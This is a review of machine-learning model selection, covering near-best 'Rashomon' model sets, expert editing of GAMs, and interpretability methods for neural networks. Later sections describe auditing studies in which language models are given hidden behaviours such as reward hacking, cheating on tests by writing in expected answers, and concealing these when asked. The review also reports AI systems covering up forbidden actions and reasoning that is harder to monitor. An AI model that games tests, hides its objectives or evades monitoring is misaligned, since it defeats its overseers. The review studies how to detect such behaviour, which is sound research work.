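Here ω is the list of weights, ω꜀ is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q determines how far it extends in each direction. With a single weight, a centre of 0.4 and a Q of 25, the formula allows any weight from 0.2 to 0.6.

To apply a monotonicity rule, the computer finds the weights closest to the centre, as measured by Q, that never decrease from one range to the next. If even those weights lie outside the ellipsoid, no model in the approximate set obeys the rule, so the expert learns that the rule conflicts with the data. The computer can also draw many GAMs from the set to check whether they all share a feature. This could help an expert interpret the jump in predicted risk at age 86 in the pneumonia model. If half of the near-best GAMs lacked the jump, it would probably be an accident of the sample, but if all of them had it, it could still reflect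 how doctors treat people over 85.

Hospitals often use scoring systems, in which staff add up a few whole numbers. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm that produces a pool of good scoring systems within minutes, though not a complete list. It finds many near-best logistic regressions that use different features, multiplies each one's weights by various constants, and rounds them to whole numbers. Multiplying first preserves more information. For example, weights of 1.45, 0.87 and 0.47 round to 1, 1 and 0, but doubling them first gives 3, 2 and 1.

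Two scores from the same pool estimate the chance that a breast lesion is malignant, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. The first subtracts two points for an oval shape. The second ignores oval shapes but adds a point for patients aged 45 or over. For a 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other listed features, the first gives a risk of 23% and the second gives 35%. A radiologist may have good grounds for preferring one of them, even though the AUCs provide almost no basis for choosing.

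Speed limited the early algorithms. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, introduced a much faster algorithm, PRAXIS, which estimates how good a half-built tree could become instead of calculating a strict bound. It quickly fills in the rest of the tree with reasonable choices and drops the tree if the result is over the threshold. This can discard some good trees, but where a complete list was available for comparison, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average. On health data from 253,680 people, it took 0.8 seconds, compared with about nine minutes for TreeFARMS. It also finished in 40 minutes on a physics dataset with 11 million examples, which no other method tested could complete within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

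All of these methods assume that someone has already chosen the type of model. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) search across up to six types at once, including boosted trees and neural networks. Their algorithm trains some models and uses the results to predict which other settings would give near-best models. They applied it to COMPAS, a much-studied dataset on whether American defendants reoffended within two years. Most of the TreeFARMS trees relied either heavily or hardly at all on one feature based on prior offences, while most models in the wider set relied on it moderately. An expert who saw only the trees would get a distorted view of the options. But the wider set contains many models that nobody can read, and the algorithm can favour readable ones only if the other types are excluded beforehand.

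### Tools for choosing and editing

A thousand trees are too many to read one by one. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that arranges them in rings, with the first question in the inner ring and later questions further out. Users can click on a segment to see only the trees that start that way, or filter the trees by accuracy, size and the features they use. In an example with 1,365 near-best trees for COMPAS, every tree uses prior offences, and 33 use neither age nor sex. A user who objects to predicting crime from age or sex can go straight to those 33. The user in the example is imaginary, and the paper reports no test with real users. A later tool, described in *VAR* (Iin, 2025), uses heat maps and scatter plots to help developers compare near-best trees, including on cases with missing data.

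*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets an expert redraw a GAM's curves by hand and immediately see the effect on accuracy. In the pneumonia model, the team removed the asthma effect and smoothed the jump at age 86. The model also gave people over 100 a much lower risk than people slightly younger, so the team raised it to match. That edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it changed two correct predictions to false alarms among the 28 patients affected. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

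Another model predicted which of 26,564 children needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its predicted risk had a peak at a body temperature of 96°F that made no physiological sense, so the physician on the team removed it. A colleague without medical training might also have smoothed out a flat stretch in the curve for breathing rate, but the physician kept it because moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't have sepsis.

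Wang and colleagues tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, who edited a loan model for about an hour. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.1 for ease of use and 7.0 for enjoyment. The researchers did not measure whether the edits improved the model. The participants volunteered through the website of a GAM software library, so they were probably inclined to like such tools.

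The participants disagreed about what to edit. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to keep the curve consistent and the other because a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. A third said they would ask a finance expert, and a fourth deliberately left it in.

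Most doctors can understand a GAM's curves, which they need to do before they can object to what the model has learned. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann et al., 2020), twelve doctors judged statements about eight curves from a clinical model as true or false. They were right 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study doesn't show how often their objections would be right.

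*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose among 92 GAMs that predicted demand for rental bicycles about equally well. The GAMs differed in the number of features, the detail of the curves and whether some curves had to be monotonic. In the study, 108 people with management experience rated how helpful various GAMs were for understanding demand. An algorithm used these ratings to pick a final GAM for each of 53 people, and the other 55 received one at random.

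The 53 people ended up with 44 different GAMs, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people's needs differ. The number alone is weak evidence of this, because assigning the 92 GAMs at random would have given 53 people about 40 different ones. Individuals' fairly consistent ratings of GAMs with the same setting are better evidence. But the personalised GAMs didn't help people write better insights about the business. On a six-point scale, the insights averaged 1.82 with a personalised GAM and 1.88 with a random one. The experiment didn't test whether the chosen GAMs were more correct.

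### When nobody can list the models

A large neural network has far too many near-best versions to list, and few people could read them. Researchers can instead train a handful of networks to differ from one another and let a person choose. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, from 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did this by penalising a network for using features that an earlier network had already used. They add a term to the usual training loss:

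λ Σ (Aₙ𝒹 × gₙ𝒹)²

Here gₙ𝒹 measures how strongly the network's output for example n responds to a small change in feature d. Aₙ𝒹 is 1 if the earlier network relied on that feature for that example and 0 if it didn't. The penalty is large when the new network responds to the same features, so training pushes it towards different ones. The researchers can repeat this until no accurate alternative remains.

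One test of the idea used tiny coloured pictures that two rules could classify perfectly. One rule was that the four corner pixels had the same colour. The other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Ordinary training produced a network that used the corners, and adding the penalty produced one that used the top row. Someone who knew which rule was intended could then choose between the two networks.

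DivDis, a 2022 method from Lee, Yao and Finn, also uses unlabelled examples from where the model will be deployed. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Training makes every head fit the labelled data and pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples to be statistically independent. In the earlier example of birds in woodland and cars on streets, the unlabelled photographs might include birds on streets. One head could then learn to classify by shape and another by background.

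A few labels can be enough to choose between the heads, especially if they are for photographs on which the heads disagree. Suppose the heads behave like the earlier models C and D, and make their errors independently within each kind of setting. When they disagree on a photograph from deployment, the shape head would be right 90% of the time. With labels for three such photographs, it would be right on most of them about 97% of the time. A person can also compare heat maps for the two heads without any labels. This should work well when one head uses shape and the other uses background, but it may fail when both rely on the same part of the picture, as the fox experiment suggested. DivDis also needs unlabelled examples in which the shortcut and the right feature predict different labels. If every bird in those examples is still in woodland, the heads can't learn to differ in a useful way.

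### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

Experts are expensive, and a GAM may have dozens of curves to check. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving some of this work to language models. The curves in a GAM are independent of each other, so a program can write each one out as a list of ranges and values and send it to the language model separately. The language model describes each curve, points out anything that contradicts general knowledge, and suggests explanations and repairs. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt and colleagues, 2024) extends this to answering questions about a dataset and criticising a whole GAM.

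Both papers mainly offer worked examples, some of them medical. The examples show that a language model can raise sensible objections, but not how often it would object to a correct curve. The asthma pattern is an especially weak test because researchers have written about it since 2015, and their warnings are probably in the model's training data. A better test would use unpublished data, with false patterns planted in only some of the curves. Comparing the rates of correct objections and false alarms would show whether to act on the language model's advice, as with the careful and jumpy judges. Today's language models contain far more knowledge than those in the two papers, but they learned medicine largely from what people have written, so they may repeat the experts' mistakes. They will also lack unwritten local facts, such as which hospitals mark their X-ray films.

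### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin and colleagues claim that in many fields "black box models have no performance advantage over interpretable models". They attribute this to noise in the outcomes. Nobody can predict exactly who will default on a loan years from now, for example, and a complex model trained on such outcomes tends to overfit. Developers then have to simplify it, and among simpler models a larger share perform close to the best. If this is right, an expert can choose an interpretable model without giving up accuracy.

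The evidence is good for tables of meaningful features, such as credit histories and medical records. Even there, "no loss" means no detectable loss, and a one-point difference could easily go unnoticed in the loan data. The argument doesn't apply to raw images or text, where a single pixel means nothing to an expert. Rudin and colleagues make exceptions for tasks where a model is fully accurate, such as finding lesions in medical images, and for cases where nobody can build a readable model. They also note that the set of near-best models can be very small when a complicated rule exactly determines the outcome.

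Ewald and colleagues provide some evidence against the claim, at least for single trees. They counted a model as near-best if its error was within 5% of the lowest, and none of the sparse trees met that threshold on datasets about breast cancer and car evaluation. They measured error by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This puts small trees at a disadvantage because they can give only a few different probabilities, so the trees might have done better in a comparison of plain accuracy.

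A more serious limitation is that the right model may not be in the set. In the earlier X-ray example, the model that used the lungs scored ten points lower than the one that used the mark in the corner, so no reasonable tolerance would include it. Correcting the asthma pattern would also put a model outside the set if it lowered the held-out score enough. Zhong and colleagues' method can move an edited GAM back to the nearest point in the near-best set, but that could partly undo a doctor's valid correction. Listing the near-best models helps when the data leave a question open, but experts have to go outside the list when the data favor the wrong answer.

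Having thousands of tied models also makes it easier for experts to find one that matches what they expected. Suppose a list contains 600 trees in which risk rises with age and 400 in which it falls. Two doctors with opposite beliefs can each find a tree that fits their belief and has an excellent score, so the scores are no evidence for either belief. Before viewing the list, a team can write down the expert's rules, then count how many trees satisfy each rule and how many satisfy its opposite. A rule that every tree satisfies has some support from the data, as the importance of prior offences does in COMPAS. When the trees are divided, the choice rests entirely on the expert's judgment.

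None of the studies described here compared how an expert's choice from such a list and the top-scoring model performed after deployment. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt their edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there. One of the seven data scientists said that enforcing monotonicity and removing small bumps had made models more accurate in use, which is the closest Wang and colleagues have to evidence from deployment. The paper gives no figures, and people whose edits had made models worse would have had less reason to volunteer to try an editing tool.

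## Reading the internals of neural networks to tell equal-scoring models apart

An expert can reject a decision tree because it predicts that risk falls with age. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, has no such readable rule. For each word, it computes a long list of unlabelled numbers. Before experts can apply prior knowledge to a transformer, they have to find parts with a recognisable meaning and check that those parts help predict how the model will behave on new data.

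### Two rules for parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 270 small transformers. They trained each one to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Every true string in the training data satisfied both rules and every false string broke both, so a model could learn either rule.

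The two rules give different answers on new strings such as "())(". This string has two parentheses of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule, but its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened, so it is false under the nesting rule. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-out strings. On 1,000 new strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, while 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18 answered according to whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They could not have used that shortcut alone on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong, so their answers on those strings would not have revealed it.

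The researchers examined each model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. An attention head gives each earlier symbol a weight that controls how much information the current position takes from it. The researchers recorded these weights only on ordinary strings, at the end of each string, where the model produces its answer. Some heads consistently separated the symbols at which closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other symbols, giving one group higher weights than the other. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of symbol.

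Anyone who understands nesting would expect a model with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting answer to most of the new strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was weaker evidence that a model would not follow the rule, because 32% of the models that mostly gave the nesting answer had none.

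Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of evidence on held-out models. The table gives the AUC for ranking nesting models above the others. The settings are the number of layers and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

| Evidence about the model | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
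| Its settings alone, including the number of heads | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The first column overstates how easy the task is, because the one-layer models never learned the nesting rule or had a hierarchical head. In the second column, each test group contained 30 models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, so most of the differences between them came from random seeds. A team faces a similar choice when one training procedure produces several models with equal scores. Choosing by the hierarchical head would find the nesting model about 73% of the time, compared with about half the time when choosing by score.

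The general statistics did slightly better than the head, although they included nothing about nesting. But a program had to learn how to use them from other models whose answers to the new strings were already known. A person who understood the task could have proposed the head as evidence without knowing those answers.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, so a model could learn either to move the first auxiliary to the front or to move the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct question begins with "does" but moving the first auxiliary produces "doesn't". In 59 of the models, the researchers found an attention head that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention just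 before the question began.

The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of those 59 models (76%) mostly followed the correct rule, compared with 8 of the other 20 (40%). About two thirds of all the models followed the correct rule, so finding the head raised the chance by only about nine points, while not finding it lowered the chance by about 27. If a team had objected to every model without the head, it would have objected to about 46% of the models with the wrong rule and 15% of those with the right one. The ratio is about 3, not far below the careful judge's 4 in the earlier example. Since all 79 models had perfect held-out accuracy, the team would have lost no accuracy by acting on its objections.

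### A sign that is not a cause

The natural explanation is that the hierarchical head carries out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in the parentheses models to spread its attention evenly, which destroys the pattern. If the heads carried out the rule, the models should then have followed it less often.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always favoured the symbols that violated the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less often after losing the pattern. Other heads favoured the violations only when the last symbol was itself a violation, and otherwise favoured the remaining symbols. Models with this second type followed the rule more often after losing the pattern. Both types were signs that a model followed the rule, but the second type made it do so less often.

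This reversal appeared when the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. Someone choosing a model in advance could see only their behaviour on ordinary strings. When the researchers classified the heads that way, removing the pattern tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types, probably partly because a quarter of the second type switched to favouring violations on the new strings. In the question-forming models, removing the pattern changed almost nothing.

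So someone who judges a model by plausibility can be right about its rule and wrong about how it works. Being right about the rule is enough to choose between finished models, but editing a model also requires understanding how it works, because an engineer who strengthened a sensible-looking head might weaken the behaviour it seemed to support.

The deletion test, the usual test of faithfulness, could also have misled a team here. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A team that ran the test on its held-out data would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, and might have discarded useful evidence.

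But a sign that isn't a cause is less dependable when circumstances change. Li and colleagues compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. Such a link can predict well in the population studied and fail in another. The fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.73 may partly reflect this, though the models in the second column were also harder to tell apart. The researchers also knew both candidate rules beforehand and could check their idea against hundreds of models. Neither is normally possible with a large language model.

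### Finding parts with a meaning

In the parentheses models, a person could recognise what a single head was doing, but the individual units of a language model, called neurons, rarely have one clear meaning. One explanation is that the network represents concepts as directions in the space of its neurons' values, and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, so that each neuron contributes to many concepts.

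A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates the model's internal state x by

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ,

where b is a constant, each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at a time. A person then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and tries to name that feature.

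In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained autoencoders on the internal state of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of the time. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on pictures of it, even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were typically active at once. About 65% of its features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words). The features also accounted for only about two thirds of the variation in the model's internal state, so a person reading them could not judge the rest. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features capture what the model computes.

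### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used such features to let a person correct a model without any data that exposed its flaw. The model classified short biographies as those of professors or nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so a held-out score could not show whether a classifier used profession or gender.

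Their procedure is called SHIFT. First, it finds the features that most affect the classifier's answers. The effect of a feature is

m(with the feature set to zero) − m(with the feature as it was),

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, its effect is about 0.51 − 0.11 = 0.40. Computing this separately for every feature would be slow, so the researchers estimated all the effects from the network's gradients.

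This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that made it most active and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the edited classifier on the original data.

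They then measured accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it ignored gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
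| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. After the edit and retraining, it was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, and nearly as accurate on the worst-performing group. Concept bottleneck probing, the main alternative that also needed no balanced labels, helped less. It classifies a text by how closely the model's internal state matches a list of named concepts.

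To test the human judgement, the researchers also used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender (second-last row). The person's choices, made without those labels, gave the same accuracy for profession and did better for the worst group. The same approach failed with neurons because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them, so they couldn't tell which to remove.

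This is the clearest evidence in this area that a person's knowledge can improve how a neural network behaves on new data, but it comes from one task and a small language model with 70 million parameters. The people who marked the features had also designed the dataset, so they knew that gender was the shortcut. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but they didn't test it with someone who lacked it. They also didn't test it on a sound classifier, where a person might have removed 55 useful features.

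### Simpler methods catch up

Concept bottleneck probing and neurons were fairly weak baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with stronger methods for building probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal state. The tests covered difficult conditions where meaningful features ought to help, such as scarce data, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. Sparse autoencoder features did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations, but the researchers later got similar results without them.

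Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model represents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial internal states from known features. Logistic regression probes trained on labelled examples of each feature reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. This gap makes it less likely that the earlier disappointing results came only from noise in the language model tests.

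The comparison isn't quite fair to the autoencoder, which receives no labels. A team can train a probe for gender only if it already suspects gender, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. People in the experiments with unknown image shortcuts struggled because they didn't know what to look for either. But when a radiologist already suspects the marker on an X-ray, these results suggest that the team should label some examples and train a probe. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the network contains the information, which the network may not use.

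Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise that last objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They think developers should stop trying to explain models after training. Their company, Guide Labs, built an eight-billion-parameter language model whose predictions pass through a layer of named concepts. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these concepts and from a remaining unnamed part, much as the curves add up in a GAM. To train the model, they labelled text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts.

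The model's average benchmark result was within about 10% of the results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also report that the concept layer's overhead stayed small and fixed as models grew. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it weakens the assumption that readable models are possible only for tables of data. Even when we know exactly how much a concept contributed, a person still has to check that its name is right and that the important contributions don't come from the unnamed part.

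### Searching for a planted behaviour

A language model can pass its developers' tests and still have a tendency that appears only in certain conversations. To test whether people can find such a tendency, researchers plant one, train the model to hide it, and ask teams who don't know what it is to investigate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of the four teams found the planted objective, which was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing what its developers want.

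That result shows that investigators can sometimes find what a model does not reveal when asked. But the study had only four teams and one model, too few to measure how much each tool contributes, and a team can't take part again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed.

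Each of the 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some models favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and others cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

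The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every condition and received one extra tool in each. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows the success rate over all the models, with 16 attempts per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
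| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected beforehand by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change the model's input and read its output. Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the milder concealment method. On these models, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

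Tools for reading a model's internals did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 when it wrote varied openings for the model's answers, a method that needs no access to the internals.

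In other cases the agent had the evidence and missed it, as people did in the experiments with heat maps. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output format of such problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it, and that a tool that finds good evidence won't necessarily help the investigator. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make somewhat better use of such evidence.

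The benchmark doesn't show how far to trust the agent when it reports a fault in a model. All 56 models have a planted behaviour to find, and the agent isn't penalised for its nine wrong guesses, so the 58% success rate is a hit rate with no false-alarm rate to compare it with. False alarms are a real concern because the models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because this kind of narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

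### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that finding out why a model gives its answers should count as part of evaluating it. They require an interpretation to be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong, and reproducible, meaning other runs and other data give the same result. It must also predict what the model will do in cases nobody has tried.

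They illustrate the conditions with a model that translates "the doctor" from English into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the text mentions a doctor and makes the model choose the masculine form. If the neuron represents doctors, the model is using profession to guess gender, which is a bias. If it represents men, the model is simply using the person's gender. Both interpretations fit the training data, and only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can show which is correct.

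An interpretation can be as underspecified as the model it describes. People will tend to choose the reading that seems more natural, and the explanation will look equally convincing whichever one they choose.

Reading the internals could also show that a model does not rely on a suspected shortcut. Lee and colleagues describe research on datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often get the answer from just one of the two sentences, but a later study found that models trained on both did not necessarily use this shortcut. A team that rejected a model only because its training data contained a shortcut might therefore reject a sound one.

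The most obvious objection is that current methods don't meet the conditions. Lee and colleagues largely agree, and none of the four families of methods they rate meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because their features depend on the text used to train them. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing all three conditions. The failing rating for prediction seems too harsh given the parentheses experiment, at least for small models.

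Interpretation also risks being circular, because if the only way to confirm an interpretation is to see whether it predicts the model's behaviour on new data, a team with such data could simply test the model on it. A team can avoid this by confirming a method on some models and then applying it to others. Li and colleagues did this when they applied their head to settings that were not used to develop it. Similarly, a hospital could check a method on older models whose performance at several sites is known, then use it on a new model before any labels arrive. Only experiments can establish how far a method can be applied beyond the models on which it worked.

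### What developers do with internal evidence

Large AI companies have shifted from trying to explain whole networks toward solving particular problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now picks specific safety problems and measures progress by experiment.

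*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains a similar change at Anthropic. The team previously aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal state directly.

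The Anthropic team also investigates incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. It uses evidence from a model's internals to work out why the model acted as it did. These investigators have an advantage over someone choosing between candidate models, because they already know that something went wrong and roughly where to look.

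Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. But according to Lindsey, such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A worrying result can justify holding a model back for more tests, but a reassuring one is much weaker grounds for releasing it.

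## When the expert is wrong, and how to test a suspicion

Anyone who overrules a held-out score is trusting their own judgement over a calculation. Psychologists have compared the two for almost a century, and the calculation has usually done at least as well.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. It compared three prison psychiatrists' predictions of who would succeed on parole with a count of how many of 21 facts about each man, such as age and previous offences, were in his favour. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

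Having more information than a formula did not make the experts more accurate. In a 1943 study, counsellors interviewed new college students and read their test scores, school records and an eight-page questionnaire before predicting their grades. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a later correction changed the experts' one apparent win to a tie. Grove then collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, and published the full analysis with four colleagues in 2000. By Grove and Meehl's 1996 count, the formula was clearly better than the experts in 64 studies, about equal in 64, and clearly worse in 8. A difference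 of 60% against 50% correct was enough to count as clear. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and in most of the studies they had all the formula's information and more. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, also concludes that his 1954 findings have held up.

This is the best argument against overriding a score, but it doesn't fully apply to choosing a model, because the experts in these studies were predicting individual cases, not deciding between two formulas. Experts also helped make some of the winning formulas. Burgess counted the facts that experts considered favourable. Another formula predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using 30 variables that included psychiatrists' own ratings. A researcher had set the weights by judgement, based on earlier studies. Of the patients who went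 into remission, the formula was right about roughly 90% and the psychiatric staff about roughly 52%. The record is therefore evidence against having experts weigh up the facts afresh for each person, but it is compatible with having them decide what a formula should contain, which is close to what a doctor does when rejecting a model because of a feature.

Grove and Meehl also answer clinicians who object that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit their patients. If the formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians, it can lose 10% in a new clinic and still be better. This argument is reasonable for a formula with a few variables that people chose. A neural network that finds its own features can lose much more, as the COVID-19 models did when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on images from another source. But Grove and Meehl's practical advice works for both. They suggest using the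 formula for a few hundred cases and having someone count the hits and misses.

### Broken legs

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that the professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The friend should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will keep the professor at home and the formula has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in the data.

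The example works because the fact is easy to check, almost determines the outcome, and is missing from the formula. If the clinicians' extra information had often been like this, they should have outperformed the formula in more than 8 of the 136 studies. They probably relied just as heavily on much weaker facts.

In model selection, the closest equivalent to a broken leg is a fact about deployment. For example, web pages have no newsgroup headers, and a radiographer may know that the new hospitals mark their films at random. Anyone can check these facts, and the held-out data cannot contain them. A feeling that a heat map looks odd is much weaker evidence. So is a belief that the risk of death shouldn't jump at age 86, because the expert may be wrong about medicine.

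A team choosing a model usually has time to test its suspicion, unlike the friend, who has to decide before tonight's film. The test is often worth doing because the choice will affect every later case.

### Odd features that turned out to be real

A network sometimes highlights part of an image that doctors don't normally use. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that it can be hard to tell whether the region is an artefact or a meaningful pattern that people have missed.

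Beck, Sangoi and colleagues reported such a pattern in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011). Their program, C-Path, measured 6,642 features in microscope images of tumours from 248 women in the Netherlands and learned to predict survival. Its predictions were also strongly associated with survival among 328 patients in Vancouver. Doctors grade these cancers by the same three features of the tissue, according to *Image analysis system predicts breast cancer survival* in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. C-Path found useful information in the stroma, the tissue between the cancer cells. Beck told The Stanford Daily that a model built on the stroma predicted outcomes better than one built only on the cancer cells.

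A pathologist who expected the cancer cells to matter most could easily have rejected the better of those two models, although no pathologist was asked to choose between them. A radiologist would rightly reject a model that relied on a metal marker, yet in both cases a heat map would highlight areas away from the disease. The results from Vancouver, rather than a heat map, show that the stroma's predictive value was not an accident of the Dutch images.

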